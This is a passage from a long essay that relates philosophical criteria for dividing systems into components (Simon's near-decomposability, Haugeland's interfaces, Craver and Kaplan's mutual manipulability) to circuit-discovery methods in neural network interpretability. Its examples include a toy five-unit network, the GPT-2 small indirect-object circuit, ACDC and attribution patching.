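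Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, applies near-decomposability to networks whose links differ in strength. The analyst picks the one type of interaction that matters for the problem, then sorts the links into classes from strong to weak, using knowledge of the field and the accuracy the problem requires. Yang observes that the matrix of a real system usually does not fall into neat blocks, so his method splits it into several matrices, one for each class of strength, and looks for groups in each. This produces a nested set of units, but an analyst who sorted the links differently could find different units in the same data.

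Simon found an exception to the block pattern. In an economy, most prices and quantities depend strongly on only a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to almost every industry. He concluded that economists had to adjust the notion of decomposability to give consumption a special role. The residual stream of a transformer raises a similar problem, because every attention head and MLP reads from it and writes to it. If we counted the stream as a unit, it would interact strongly with all the others, and the whole model would form a single block. It seems better to treat the stream as the channel through which heads and MLPs interact, and to measure how much each one affects the others through it.

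### Systems that resist division

Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why he expected near-decomposability in nature. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts and must put their work down whenever a customer telephones. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces each time he is interrupted. Hora loses only a little work because he builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon inferred that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build on, so most of the complex things we find should consist of subsystems.

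This argument gives little reason to think that trained neural networks are nearly decomposable, because training usually adjusts all the weights together in small steps and doesn't have to finish one part before starting another.

Around 1970, the biologist Richard Levins drew a different lesson from evolution, arguing that the subsystems of an evolved system have developed together and may not be obviously separable (quoted in Schierwagen, 2018, *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*). Such a system can be divided in many ways, and it may be hard to tell which subsystems are relevant. Schierwagen also credits the philosopher William Wimsatt, along with Simon and others, with treating decomposability as a matter of degree. The scale runs from aggregate systems, which can be fully separated into their parts, to integrated systems, in which the state of almost any subsystem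 affects almost every other.

Schierwagen's argument does not support his general conclusion that cognitive scientists must give up the assumption that they can understand a complex cognitive system by taking it apart. He describes nearly decomposable systems as ones in which the interactions between components are negligible for what the system can do, while Simon described them as weak but not negligible. Schierwagen also argues that strong nonlinear interactions make decomposition impossible, but such interactions rule out a particular division only if they cross its boundaries. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute. *Cognitive Operations in Dynamically Active Brains* treats brain regions as nearly decomposable components with specialised tasks, and notes that some researchers who study the brain as a dynamical system reject any such division. Only measurement can show where a given brain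 or network lies on Wimsatt's scale.

### Interfaces and plug points

The philosopher John Haugeland turned Simon's idea into a definition of a component, which Aizawa quotes in *Haugeland on Systems*. A component is a relatively independent and self-contained portion of a system that interacts with other components only through interfaces. An interface is a point of contact where the interactions are well-defined, reliable and relatively simple. One sign of a simple interface is that we can replace the component behind it. An engineer can swap one resistor in a circuit for another with the same resistance, because a resistor's colour and mass do not affect the rest of the circuit.

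Haugeland used this definition to argue that the mind extends beyond the body. His example was driving from Berkeley to San Jose by taking Interstate 880 south and staying on it to the end. He held that there was no simple interface between himself and the road because he constantly adjusted to it, and he counted the road as part of the cognitive system that found the way. Critics replied that coupling two things does not make one part of the other. Adams and Maher answer that Haugeland never claimed that it does. He claimed that two tightly coupled things are both parts of a third thing, which they make up together. In the governor of a steam engine, the spinning weights and the throttle valve form one coupled system, although the weights are not part of the valve.

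But tight coupling does not determine what the combined system does. Adams and Maher point out that a bungee jumper and the cord form a coupled system, yet the cord takes no part in the jumper's thinking. They therefore require a coupled system to meet a further condition to count as cognitive.

The philosopher Rick Grush proposed a related criterion based on plug points, the places where systems can be connected and disconnected. His criterion and Haugeland's give different results when a connection is easy to undo but carries a lot of information.

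Aizawa objects that biologists do not always identify systems by their interfaces. Anatomy textbooks describe a muscular system, but the muscles that turn the eye do not interact with those of the calf. They seem to belong together because they work in the same way and do the same kind of job. A commenter on Aizawa's post replied that the muscles, bones and tendons of an arm are a much better example of a system. This reply seems right for circuits too. "The muscular system" is a category, like "the induction heads of this model", whose members resemble one another but do not have to affect one another or contribute to the same behaviour.

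### Strong coupling without membership

In 2012, David Kaplan made the most detailed case against using interaction strength as a criterion. He wanted a way to decide where the mind ends, and he favoured mutual manipulability instead. Several of his objections come from Craver.

A toaster needs electric current to work, so Kaplan counts the toaster and the generator that supplies it as strongly coupled on any measure of causal strength, but nobody thinks the generator is part of the toasting mechanism. He makes the same point about the sodium-potassium pump, a protein in a neuron's membrane that uses the cell's energy to move ions against their natural flow. The neuron needs the resulting imbalance to fire, but neuroscientists generally regard the pump as a background condition of the electrical pulse rather than part of its mechanism.

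The toaster is a weaker example than it looks. Haugeland's criterion concerns how complicated an interaction is, and the toaster's interaction with its power supply is simple, even though cutting the current has a large effect. The supply delivers a steady voltage through a plug, and any other source of the same voltage would do. The criterion therefore puts the boundary at the plug, where most people would put it. Simon's criterion gives a similar result if the generator serves a whole town, because one toaster then has almost no effect on the generator.

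The pump is harder to exclude because it sits in the same membrane as the channels that produce the pulse and moves the same ions. Simon could reply by distinguishing the short run from the long run. If the neuron's store of ions runs down slowly compared with the length of a pulse, the pump's activity during any one pulse hardly matters, and the pump and the channels are nearly independent over that period. This reply works only for systems whose short-run and long-run behavior can be distinguished.

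Kaplan next considers two sterile effects. Blood flow increases to active parts of the brain, and some of the light reaching the retina turns into heat instead of triggering a visual signal. Kaplan argues that researchers cannot use interaction strength to distinguish such effects from components.

The retinal heat is a problem only for a measure based on correlation, because the heat and the visual signal have a common cause and can rise and fall together without affecting each other. The blood flow is a better objection, because active neurons do increase it. Requiring influence in both directions, as when two cubicles exchange heat, would not work for a single pass through a transformer, where earlier layers affect later layers and never the reverse. A later head might respond strongly to an earlier one without affecting the answer. To exclude it, a researcher has to trace its influence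 to the output, which is a test of relevance.

Kaplan's last example, taken from the philosopher Andy Clark, is a grid of many computers linked to predict how proteins fold. The connections may carry as much data as the task demands, yet the computers remain distinct parts of the grid. This is consistent with Simon's criterion, which compares the interactions inside a unit with those across its boundary. Two computers that exchange a lot of data still count as separate units if much more data moves between each computer's own processor and memory.

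If the two kinds of traffic were equal, the grid would be a single unit by Simon's criterion. The computers would still be separate by Grush's criterion, because someone can unplug them. Grush's criterion does not help much with neural networks, because software lets a researcher disconnect anything from anything else, including one half of a neuron's incoming weights from the other half.

Kaplan also questions how Haugeland applied his own criterion. Haugeland had argued that the brain and the body are not separate components, because tens of millions of nerve pathways connect them. Kaplan cites a 2008 experiment by Velliste and colleagues, in which signals from as few as 20 to 60 neurons were enough to make a prosthetic arm reach naturally. The number of connections between two things may therefore greatly overstate how much has to pass between them. The same could be true of two attention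 heads connected by many large weights, if the model makes little use of those weights on the text it processes.

### Using relevance to choose among units

The best general reply to Kaplan is that researchers can use interaction strength to find units and then use relevance to choose among them. His objections show that an interaction measure cannot determine whether the generator belongs to the mechanism for toasting, but they do not show that it puts the boundary between generator and toaster in the wrong place.

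This reply assumes that the relevance test can exclude background conditions, which is doubtful. Kaplan excludes gravity from the mechanism for arm reaching because reaching does not change gravity. But he also treats passing the test as sufficient, not necessary, for relevance, so failing it is not grounds for excluding anything.

His test may also include too much. Krickel points out in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that an animal's leg movements pass it when the task is to find the way out of a maze. The legs help produce the behaviour, but nobody would conclude that they are part of the animal's spatial memory. Krickel therefore adds the condition that cognitive components must be "behaviour unspecific". Circuit researchers face a similar problem when explaining how a model recalls a fact, because the parts that turn the fact into a grammatical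 sentence also affect the output.

Researchers can also apply relevance first. Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, starts with only the mechanisms that have causally contributed to some form of intelligent behaviour. For each set of these mechanisms, he asks how probable it is that some members contribute to a given behaviour if the rest do. He then looks for a natural gap between high and low probabilities, and counts how often each mechanism appears in the sets above the gap. The mechanisms that appear often make up the cognitive system.

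Rupert's example is a person avoiding obstacles. Three visual mechanisms detect edges, estimate distance and compute shape from shading, and a fourth controls movement. These four yield fifty conditional probabilities for this one behaviour. The visual mechanisms almost always contribute together. The movement mechanism also contributes when the person crosses a familiar room in the dark, so its involvement is weaker evidence that the visual mechanisms are contributing.

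Unlike Simon's measure, Rupert's can be high for two mechanisms that do not interact, because it measures the probability that they contribute together. Two mechanisms can contribute on all the same occasions without ever affecting each other, just as a car's headlights and windscreen wipers may both be on whenever it rains at night.

The units a researcher finds can depend on whether they measure interactions before or after narrowing the analysis to one behaviour. Suppose an attention head copies names in some prompts and closes brackets in others. If the researcher measures interactions over all kinds of text, the head may be grouped into one large unit with the components it interacts with in either task. If the researcher first keeps only what matters for copying names, the unit is smaller because it excludes components that interact with the head only when it closes brackets. But the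 boundaries between units then depend on the behaviour, so the same head may belong to a different unit when the researcher studies bracket closing.

### Why the criterion does not transfer directly to a neural network

In Simon's example of a building, a room counts as a unit because its temperature evens out before the whole building's does, since interactions are strong within rooms and weak between them. A single forward pass of a transformer (one run of the computation from input to output) has no comparable settling process. Each head and MLP block computes its output once at each token position and passes it on. The parts do not repeatedly adjust to one another until they reach equilibrium, so no group of them can reach it sooner than the rest.

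The rates at which the building's temperatures even out are the eigenvalues of its matrix of coefficients (with the sign reversed and each cubicle's total heat loss on the diagonal). We can write a similar matrix for a neural network by numbering the units in the order in which they compute and recording how much a small change in each unit directly changes each later one. Since no unit affects itself or an earlier unit, all the entries on the diagonal and on one side of it are zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are all zero, whatever its other entries are. For example, four units in a chain have four zero eigenvalues whether the effects between them are 1, 0.01 and 1 or 1, 1 and 1. The eigenvalues therefore can't be used to detect a weak link like the one that divided the building into two rooms.

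A weak link can also matter more in a network than in a building. For the first few hours, we can ignore the wall between the rooms and still predict every temperature fairly well. In the chain of four units, however, the first unit can affect the last only through the link of 0.01. If the final effect were 100 instead of 1, the chain would pass on a small change at its original size. So a boundary that has only weak links across it may still carry all the information that the output depends on.

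Some recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves, are more like Simon's building because they settle into a stable state. Near that state, a researcher could calculate the rates at which small disturbances fade and look for a gap between fast and slow rates, as in the building. A language model also runs repeatedly when it writes, since each new token becomes part of the next input. But it does not settle towards an equilibrium, and the next token can change its internal state completely.

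Anyone who applies Simon's idea to a transformer therefore has to replace his two properties. A researcher could replace short-run independence with the requirement that changing the activations in one group of units has little effect on the activations in another. The researcher could replace dependence on averages with the requirement that a few numbers summarise everything one group passes to another, which is close to Haugeland's simple interface. For both requirements, the researcher still has to choose which inputs to use, how large a change to make, and whether to count only direct effects or also those that pass through other units.

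A further difficulty is that activations have no common scale, whereas the building's coefficients are comparable because every temperature is in degrees. Many networks use neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we double all the weights and the constant feeding into such a neuron and halve all the weights leading out of it, the network computes exactly the same function. But a measure based on the raw size of the weights could divide the two versions into different components.

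## One small network judged by both criteria

A network with five candidate units is small enough to put through both criteria by hand. The one below is constructed for illustration. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1, equally often, and its units compute

$$a_1 = x, \qquad a_2 = x, \qquad s = 10a_1 + 10a_2, \qquad r = \min(1,\, a_1 + a_2), \qquad k = 1.$$

The output is $y = \max(0,\, r + k - 1)$, and the behaviour to explain is that $y$ always equals $x$. The units $a_1$ and $a_2$ each hold a copy of the input. The unit $r$ is an OR gate that is on if at least one copy is on, and the output is an AND gate that is on only if both $r$ and $k$ are on. The unit $s$ adds the two copies with large weights, but it has no outgoing weight, so it cannot affect the output.

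### Removing units one at a time

Suppose a researcher runs the network with $x = 1$ and sets one unit at a time to zero. The output falls from 1 to 0 if that unit is $r$ or $k$, but stays at 1 if it is $s$, $a_1$ or $a_2$. Setting $a_1$ and $a_2$ to zero together also reduces the output to 0, because $r$ then receives no input.

A researcher who counted only units with an effect of their own would therefore propose a circuit of $r$ and $k$, which leaves out both units that bring in the input. A search that permanently discards units whose removal does no harm does slightly better. If it tries $a_1$ first, it discards $a_1$, which makes $a_2$ indispensable, and ends with $a_2$, $r$ and $k$. If it tries $a_2$ first, it keeps $a_1$ instead. Both circuits from the search reproduce the behaviour, but each omits a unit that works in exactly the same way as one it includes.

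Automated searches also have this problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a toy transformer in which two attention heads feed an OR gate. None of the three search methods tested in the paper identified both heads as inputs to the gate.

Activation patching can find $a_1$ and $a_2$ if the researcher copies in the right direction. Copying $a_1$ from the run with $x = 0$ into the run with $x = 1$ does not change the output, because $a_2$ is still on. Copying $a_1$ from the run with $x = 1$ into the run with $x = 0$ turns the output on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first direction noising and the second denoising, and explains that, in general, denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate and noising finds both inputs of an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that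 denoising can miss one or both inputs of an AND gate. Neither direction finds $k$, because $k$ has the same value in both runs.

### The matched experiments

The table below shows the results of the matched interlevel experiments for each unit. Here the behaviour starts when $x$ switches to 1, and its outcome is $y = 1$.

| Unit | Inhibit: hold at 0 while $x = 1$ | Stimulate: switch on while $x = 0$ | Observe: switch $x$ from 0 to 1 | Do the values match? |
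|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | $y$ falls to 0 | At $r = 1$, $y$ rises to 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| $a_1$ (or $a_2$) | $y$ stays at 1 | At $a_1 = 1$, $y$ rises to 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| $k$ | $y$ falls to 0 | Only at $k = 2$ does $y$ reach 1 | Stays at 1 | No |
| $s$ | $y$ stays at 1 | At $s = 20$, $y$ stays at 0 | Rises from 0 to 20 | Yes |

Only $r$ passes every test. The unit $a_1$ fails the inhibition test, as a single kidney does, but Craver and colleagues would still count it as a component.

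If the researcher treats $a_1$ and $a_2$ as one unit, that unit meets all four conditions. So does a unit made of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $s$, even though $s$ is idle. On its own, $s$ is a sterile effect. It responds to the input more strongly than any other unit, but it fails both experiments that could show an effect on the output.

The unit $k$ resembles the bottom bracket of the bicycle. Craver and colleagues also state the observation condition for variables that are either on or off. On a literal reading, $k$ meets this condition because it is on whenever the output is on. But $k$ is also on when the output is off, so the observation is no evidence that the input affects it. The other two experiments on $k$ use the values 0 and 2, which it never takes in normal operation.

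### Zero or average

A researcher would include $k$ in the circuit under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The average of $k$ over all inputs is 1, so replacing $k$ with its average does not change the network.

Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on $k$ being on, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on $k$ varying from one input to another. Mean ablation seems better for explaining how $y$ depends on $x$, because an engineer could delete $k$ and compute $y = \max(0, r)$ instead without changing the network's output for any input.

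Mean ablation also has a drawback, because it can set an activation to a value that no input produces. Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ average 0.5, for example, but neither ever equals 0.5. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models. The table gives the output after each replacement.

| Unit replaced | Zero, $x = 1$ | Average, $x = 1$ | Average, $x = 0$ |
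|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $r$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $k$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $s$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with their averages makes the output 1 for every input, so the network no longer responds to $x$. A researcher who tested only $x = 1$ would conclude that $a_1$ and $a_2$ do not matter even as a pair, because the error appears only at $x = 0$. At that input, replacing $a_1$ alone is enough to cause an error.

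### Cutting the network at its weakest links

The simplest way to apply an interaction-strength criterion is to measure interaction by the size of the weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) represented image classifiers as graphs, with each neuron as a point and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. They looked for groups of neurons with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest of the network.

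In the example, the links from $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $s$ have strength 10, and every other link has strength 1. A researcher who splits the graph in two by cutting links with the smallest possible total strength would cut one link of strength 1, either from $k$ to the output or from $r$ to the output. Either cut leaves the idle unit $s$ in a group with $a_1$ and $a_2$, because separating $s$ would mean cutting links with a total strength of 20.

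Dividing $s$ by 100 reduces its incoming weights from 10 to 0.1. The network still computes the same function, because nothing else in the network uses $s$. But the cut with the smallest total weight now isolates $s$, with a total weight of 0.2.

Rescaling can also move the boundary between units that the output depends on. Suppose we start again from the original network, multiply the weights into $a_1$ and $a_2$ by 100, and divide the weights out of them by 100. Every other unit keeps its old value on every input. The links from $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $r$ now have a strength of 0.01 each, and the minimum cut, at 0.02, separates these two units from $r$. The three versions of the network behave identically, but the minimum cut is in a different place in each.

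Filan and colleagues used a more careful measure, the normalised cut. It divides the strength of the links cut by the total strength of the links attached to each group, which discourages splitting off a unit just because all its links are weak. If we use this measure to split the example into two groups, $s$ stays with $a_1$ and $a_2$ even after we divide $s$ by 100. But multiplying $a_1$ and $a_2$ by 100 still moves $r$ from their group into the group with $k$ and the output. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to form clusters, they normalised the weights to make the clusters meaningful.

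The same kind of rescaling is possible in a transformer. An attention head uses two matrices to transform the information it moves, and only their product affects the model's output, so doubling one matrix and halving the other changes nothing in that output. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes describing networks in a form that stays the same under all such changes. That description would omit the two weights into $s$, because they can take any value without affecting $y$.

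### Measuring interaction by joint damage

Another way to avoid the problem of scale is to measure how two units interact in their effect on the output. Let $D(i)$ be the drop in $y$ at $x = 1$ when a researcher sets unit $i$ to zero, and let $D(i,j)$ be the drop when the researcher sets both $i$ and $j$ to zero. The pairwise ablation interaction is

$$\gamma(i,j) = D(i,j) - D(i) - D(j).$$

It measures how much more damage the removal of $i$ does once $j$ is already gone.

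| Pair | $D(i,j)$ | $D(i)$ | $D(j)$ | $\gamma(i,j)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| $r$ and $k$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $a_1$ and $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ and $r$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The other six pairs also score 0.

A positive value suggests redundancy, because each unit can compensate for the loss of the other. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports pairs of neurons in a digit classifier for which removing both did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports the same for a group of attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small and their backups.

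A negative value means that the damage from the two removals overlaps. Here neither unit works without the other, so once $k$ is gone the output is already off, and removing $r$ as well makes no difference. The sign is therefore essential. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), who apply the same formula to simulated fly nervous systems in *ApproxBrain*, warn that the size of $\gamma$ alone would lump together units that are dispensable one at a time and units that are each necessary.

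This hybrid of relevance and interaction strength detects $a_1$ and $a_2$, which removing units one at a time missed, and it no longer links $s$ to them. Rescaling the units does not change its results, because a unit set to zero is zero on any scale.

But $\gamma$ does not show which units affect each other. Units $r$ and $s$ each take input from $a_1$ and $a_2$, yet all four of these pairs score 0. The two pairs with non-zero scores are units that do not influence each other and only feed into the same place later on. Units $a_1$ and $a_2$ both feed into $r$, while $r$ and $k$ both feed into the output. Grouping units by $\gamma$ therefore produces groups quite different from Simon's subsystems, whose members act on one another.

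The score for $a_1$ and $r$ is 0 because $a_2$ hides the connection. Mahdavi and colleagues allow for such cases by removing some other units before calculating $\gamma$. With $a_2$ removed, the score for $a_1$ and $r$ becomes −1. Treating $a_1$ and $a_2$ as a single unit also gives a score of −1 with $r$. But the pair scores −1 with $k$ too, which it does not feed into, so the measure cannot distinguish a unit that feeds into another from one that works alongside it.

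Pairwise scores also do not add up to the effect of removing a larger group. For $a_1$, $a_2$ and $r$, the single effects sum to 1 and the pairwise interactions sum to 1, which predicts a drop of 2. The actual drop is 1, so there is a three-way interaction of −1. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports a three-way remainder in a real language model too, whether the researcher ablates with zeros or averages. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that exactly describing the effect of changing several components together requires a term for every subset of them, which soon becomes impractical.

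$\gamma$ still depends on how the researcher ablates. If the researcher replaces activations with their averages instead of zeros, every pair in the example scores 0 at $x = 1$. The effect of zero ablation also depends on which state of a unit the network represents by zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* writes the OR gate as $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a_1 - a_2)$, which equals $r$. In a network built this way, the neuron is $q = \max(0,\, 1 - a_1 - a_2)$, which is on when $r$ would be off. At $x = 1$ it is already zero, so setting it to zero has no effect, and its score with $k$ is 0 instead of −1. To see what $q$ does, a researcher has to ablate it at $x = 0$, where setting it to zero turns the output on.

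## Intervention experiments on language models

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one of its behaviours to 26 of these 144 heads, using much the same removals and replacements as in the five-unit network. Other researchers have tested this circuit so often that it is still the best example of how a relevance criterion works in practice and where it misleads, even though the model is small and the study is old.

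### Indirect object identification

The behaviour is completing a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues built test sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus that for the other name. The average across 100,000 sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

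To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This average preserves information about the grammar and that a name should come next, but not about which name appeared twice. They avoided zero ablation because later parts of the model may depend on a head's average output as a constant, and because it gave noisy results.

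They searched backwards from the output with path patching, which measures how much one head affects one destination. For each head, they

1. ran the model on a test sentence and on its three-name version, and saved every head's output;
2. ran the test sentence again with this one head's output taken from the three-name version and all other heads frozen at their original outputs, and saved what the destination would receive; and
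3. ran the test sentence once more with the saved input at the destination, and let everything after it respond normally.

A large drop in the logit difference means the path matters. Wang and colleagues first tested paths to the output and found large drops for three heads in the last layers. They called these heads name movers because the heads attend to "Mary" (average attention probability 0.59) and copy what they attend to. They then tested paths to the name movers, found the heads that steer the name movers' attention, and repeated the procedure with those heads as the destination.

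| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the repetition too, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
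| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Help to raise the score of "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

The evidence is stronger for some roles than for others. Wang and colleagues called one of the duplicate token heads and two of the induction heads "fuzzy" because their attention is so diffuse. To test what information the S-inhibition heads carry, the team replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences in which the repeated name, its earlier position, or both were wrong. With both wrong, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". The difference was −0.99 with only the position wrong and 1.77 with only the name wrong. The heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name occurred, and to a lesser extent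 which name it was.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, it should do worse when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John, it did so 0.4 per cent of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

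### How the experiments correspond to the philosophical conditions

Circuit researchers rarely cite Craver, but their main techniques correspond closely to the matched interlevel experiments.

| Technique | Condition | Example from the indirect-object study |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Inhibition (CR1i) | Replacing a head's output with its three-name average |
| Patching in an activation, or steering | Stimulation (CR1e) | Giving the S-inhibition heads outputs that point to the wrong name |
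| Recording activations | Observation (CR2*) | Measuring how strongly the name movers attend to "Mary" |
| Using activations that real inputs produce | Matching | Taking replacement values from sentences with the same template |

The S-inhibition experiment matches Craver's account of stimulation only loosely. In his account, the experimenter activates the part without the usual input and checks whether the usual outcome follows. In the S-inhibition experiment, the model received the usual sentence and the patch changed the outcome. Denoising, which copies an activation from a normal run into an altered one, is closer to what Craver described.

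Steering, or adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs, often violates the Matching condition. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which effective steering required up to ten times a feature's highest value on real text. Such an experiment shows that the direction can affect the output, but it is weak evidence about what the direction does at ordinary strength.

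Patching a unit with its activation from an altered input can change the output only if the activation differs between the two inputs and the output depends on that difference. One experiment therefore tests both directions of Craver's 2007 criterion, using a value the unit takes on a real input. Zero ablation tests only whether the output depends on the unit, so the two methods disagree about constants such as $k$ in the five-unit network.

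### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues did not want to rely on a list of heads that had passed separate tests, so they also tested the circuit as a whole. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when every head outside $C$ is ablated, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in a set $K$. The three tests are

$$\text{faithfulness:}\quad |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small;}$$

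$$\text{completeness:}\quad |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C;$$

$$\text{minimality:}\quad \text{for every } v \in C \text{ some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ makes } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ large.}$$

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model. It is complete if removing the same parts from the circuit and the model also changes their performance in the same way. It is minimal if every part affects performance in at least some version of the circuit with other parts removed.

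The OR gate in the five-unit network shows why faithfulness is not enough. With zero ablation and $x = 1$, the circuit of $a_1$, $r$ and $k$ reproduces the model's output exactly. But if we remove $K = \{a_1\}$ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the model still outputs 1 through $a_2$, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding $a_2$ makes it complete, and both copies pass the minimality test because removing either one changes the output once the other is gone. The idle unit $s$ fails that test because removing it never changes the output, whichever other units are missing. Together, the three tests identify the circuit's components, which the matched experiments could not do when applied to one unit at a time.

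In GPT-2 small, the results were mixed:

- The gap in faithfulness was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.
- For completeness, the team could not try all of the roughly 67 million subsets of 26 heads. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference.
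- Every head passed the minimality test with a score of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. The backup heads had the smallest individual effects.

The completeness failure is serious because the circuit behaves like the model under the kinds of damage Wang and colleagues thought of, but not under the worst damage that a search can find. The sets of heads that revealed the failure each mixed several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

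The tests conflict. The whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, but it contains a great deal that the task does not need. Selecting heads only for faithfulness and small circuit size gives no reason to include backups. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it was much easier to show that it was incomplete. Completeness requires adding heads that do little in an undamaged run, and how much effect a head must have to pass the minimality test is a matter of choice. A cut-off of 1 per cent admits all 26 heads, and a stricter one would exclude some backups.

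Minimality uses the absolute value of the change in logit difference, so it also admits parts that make the model worse at the task, such as the two negative name mover heads. With one of them already removed from the circuit, removing the other raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

### Automated search

Finding 26 heads by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the altered prompts, the candidate units and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then starts with the whole computational graph and works from the output back to the input. At each unit it

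1. temporarily removes one incoming edge, by giving the unit the value that would arrive along this edge on the altered prompt;
2. measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions; and
3. removes the edge permanently if the divergence has grown by less than $\tau$, and otherwise restores it.

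ACDC uses a relevance criterion with a threshold. An edge counts as a component if removing it worsens the chosen metric by at least $\tau$, given the edges that the search has already removed. In a test of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit that an earlier team had found by hand.

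That agreement is encouraging, but the earlier team had also relied on patching, so both circuits could lack parts that patching tends to miss. Another problem is that the threshold limits the increase in divergence at each step, not the total increase. Removing a thousand edges that each add just under 0.01 could add almost 10 in total. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. It missed them when it used the logit difference, because removing them improves that score. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

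ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If $a$ is an activation on the normal prompt, $a'$ its value on the altered prompt and $m$ the score for the behaviour, then the effect of patching is approximately

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The researcher runs the model once on each prompt to get the activations, then does one backward pass to get the gradient (how fast the score changes with each activation) for all units at once. The researcher then keeps the units or edges with the largest estimated effects. These estimates are good if the score changes in proportion to the activation, but bad if the score barely changes near the activation's normal value and changes steeply further away.

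The OR gate is such a case. At $x = 1$, $r = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ has already reached its maximum, so its gradient with respect to $a_1$ is zero, and attribution patching gives both copies a score of zero. A refinement averages the gradient over many inputs between the normal and the altered one. The gradient is 0 as $x$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and 1 as $x$ falls from 0.5 to 0, so it averages one half. Each copy therefore gets an estimated effect of −0.5, and the two estimates add up to the true joint effect of −1, even though ablating either copy alone would have no effect.

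*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attribution method EAP-IG-inputs has the best average result on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, although other attribution methods come close. Attribution scores are continuous, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff for what belongs in the circuit.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the indirect-object circuit at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Judged by the inhibition test alone, these heads hardly matter, even though they write the answer and are the circuit's most obvious components.

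Path patching had found the name mover heads because it froze the other heads. In the ablation experiment, later heads could respond. Several that had contributed a little now contributed much more, and the team selected eight of these as backup name movers, using a 2 per cent cut-off that they call arbitrary. The negative name movers also counted against the right answer less, and one began to count toward it, so part of the recovery came from this change rather than from the backup heads.

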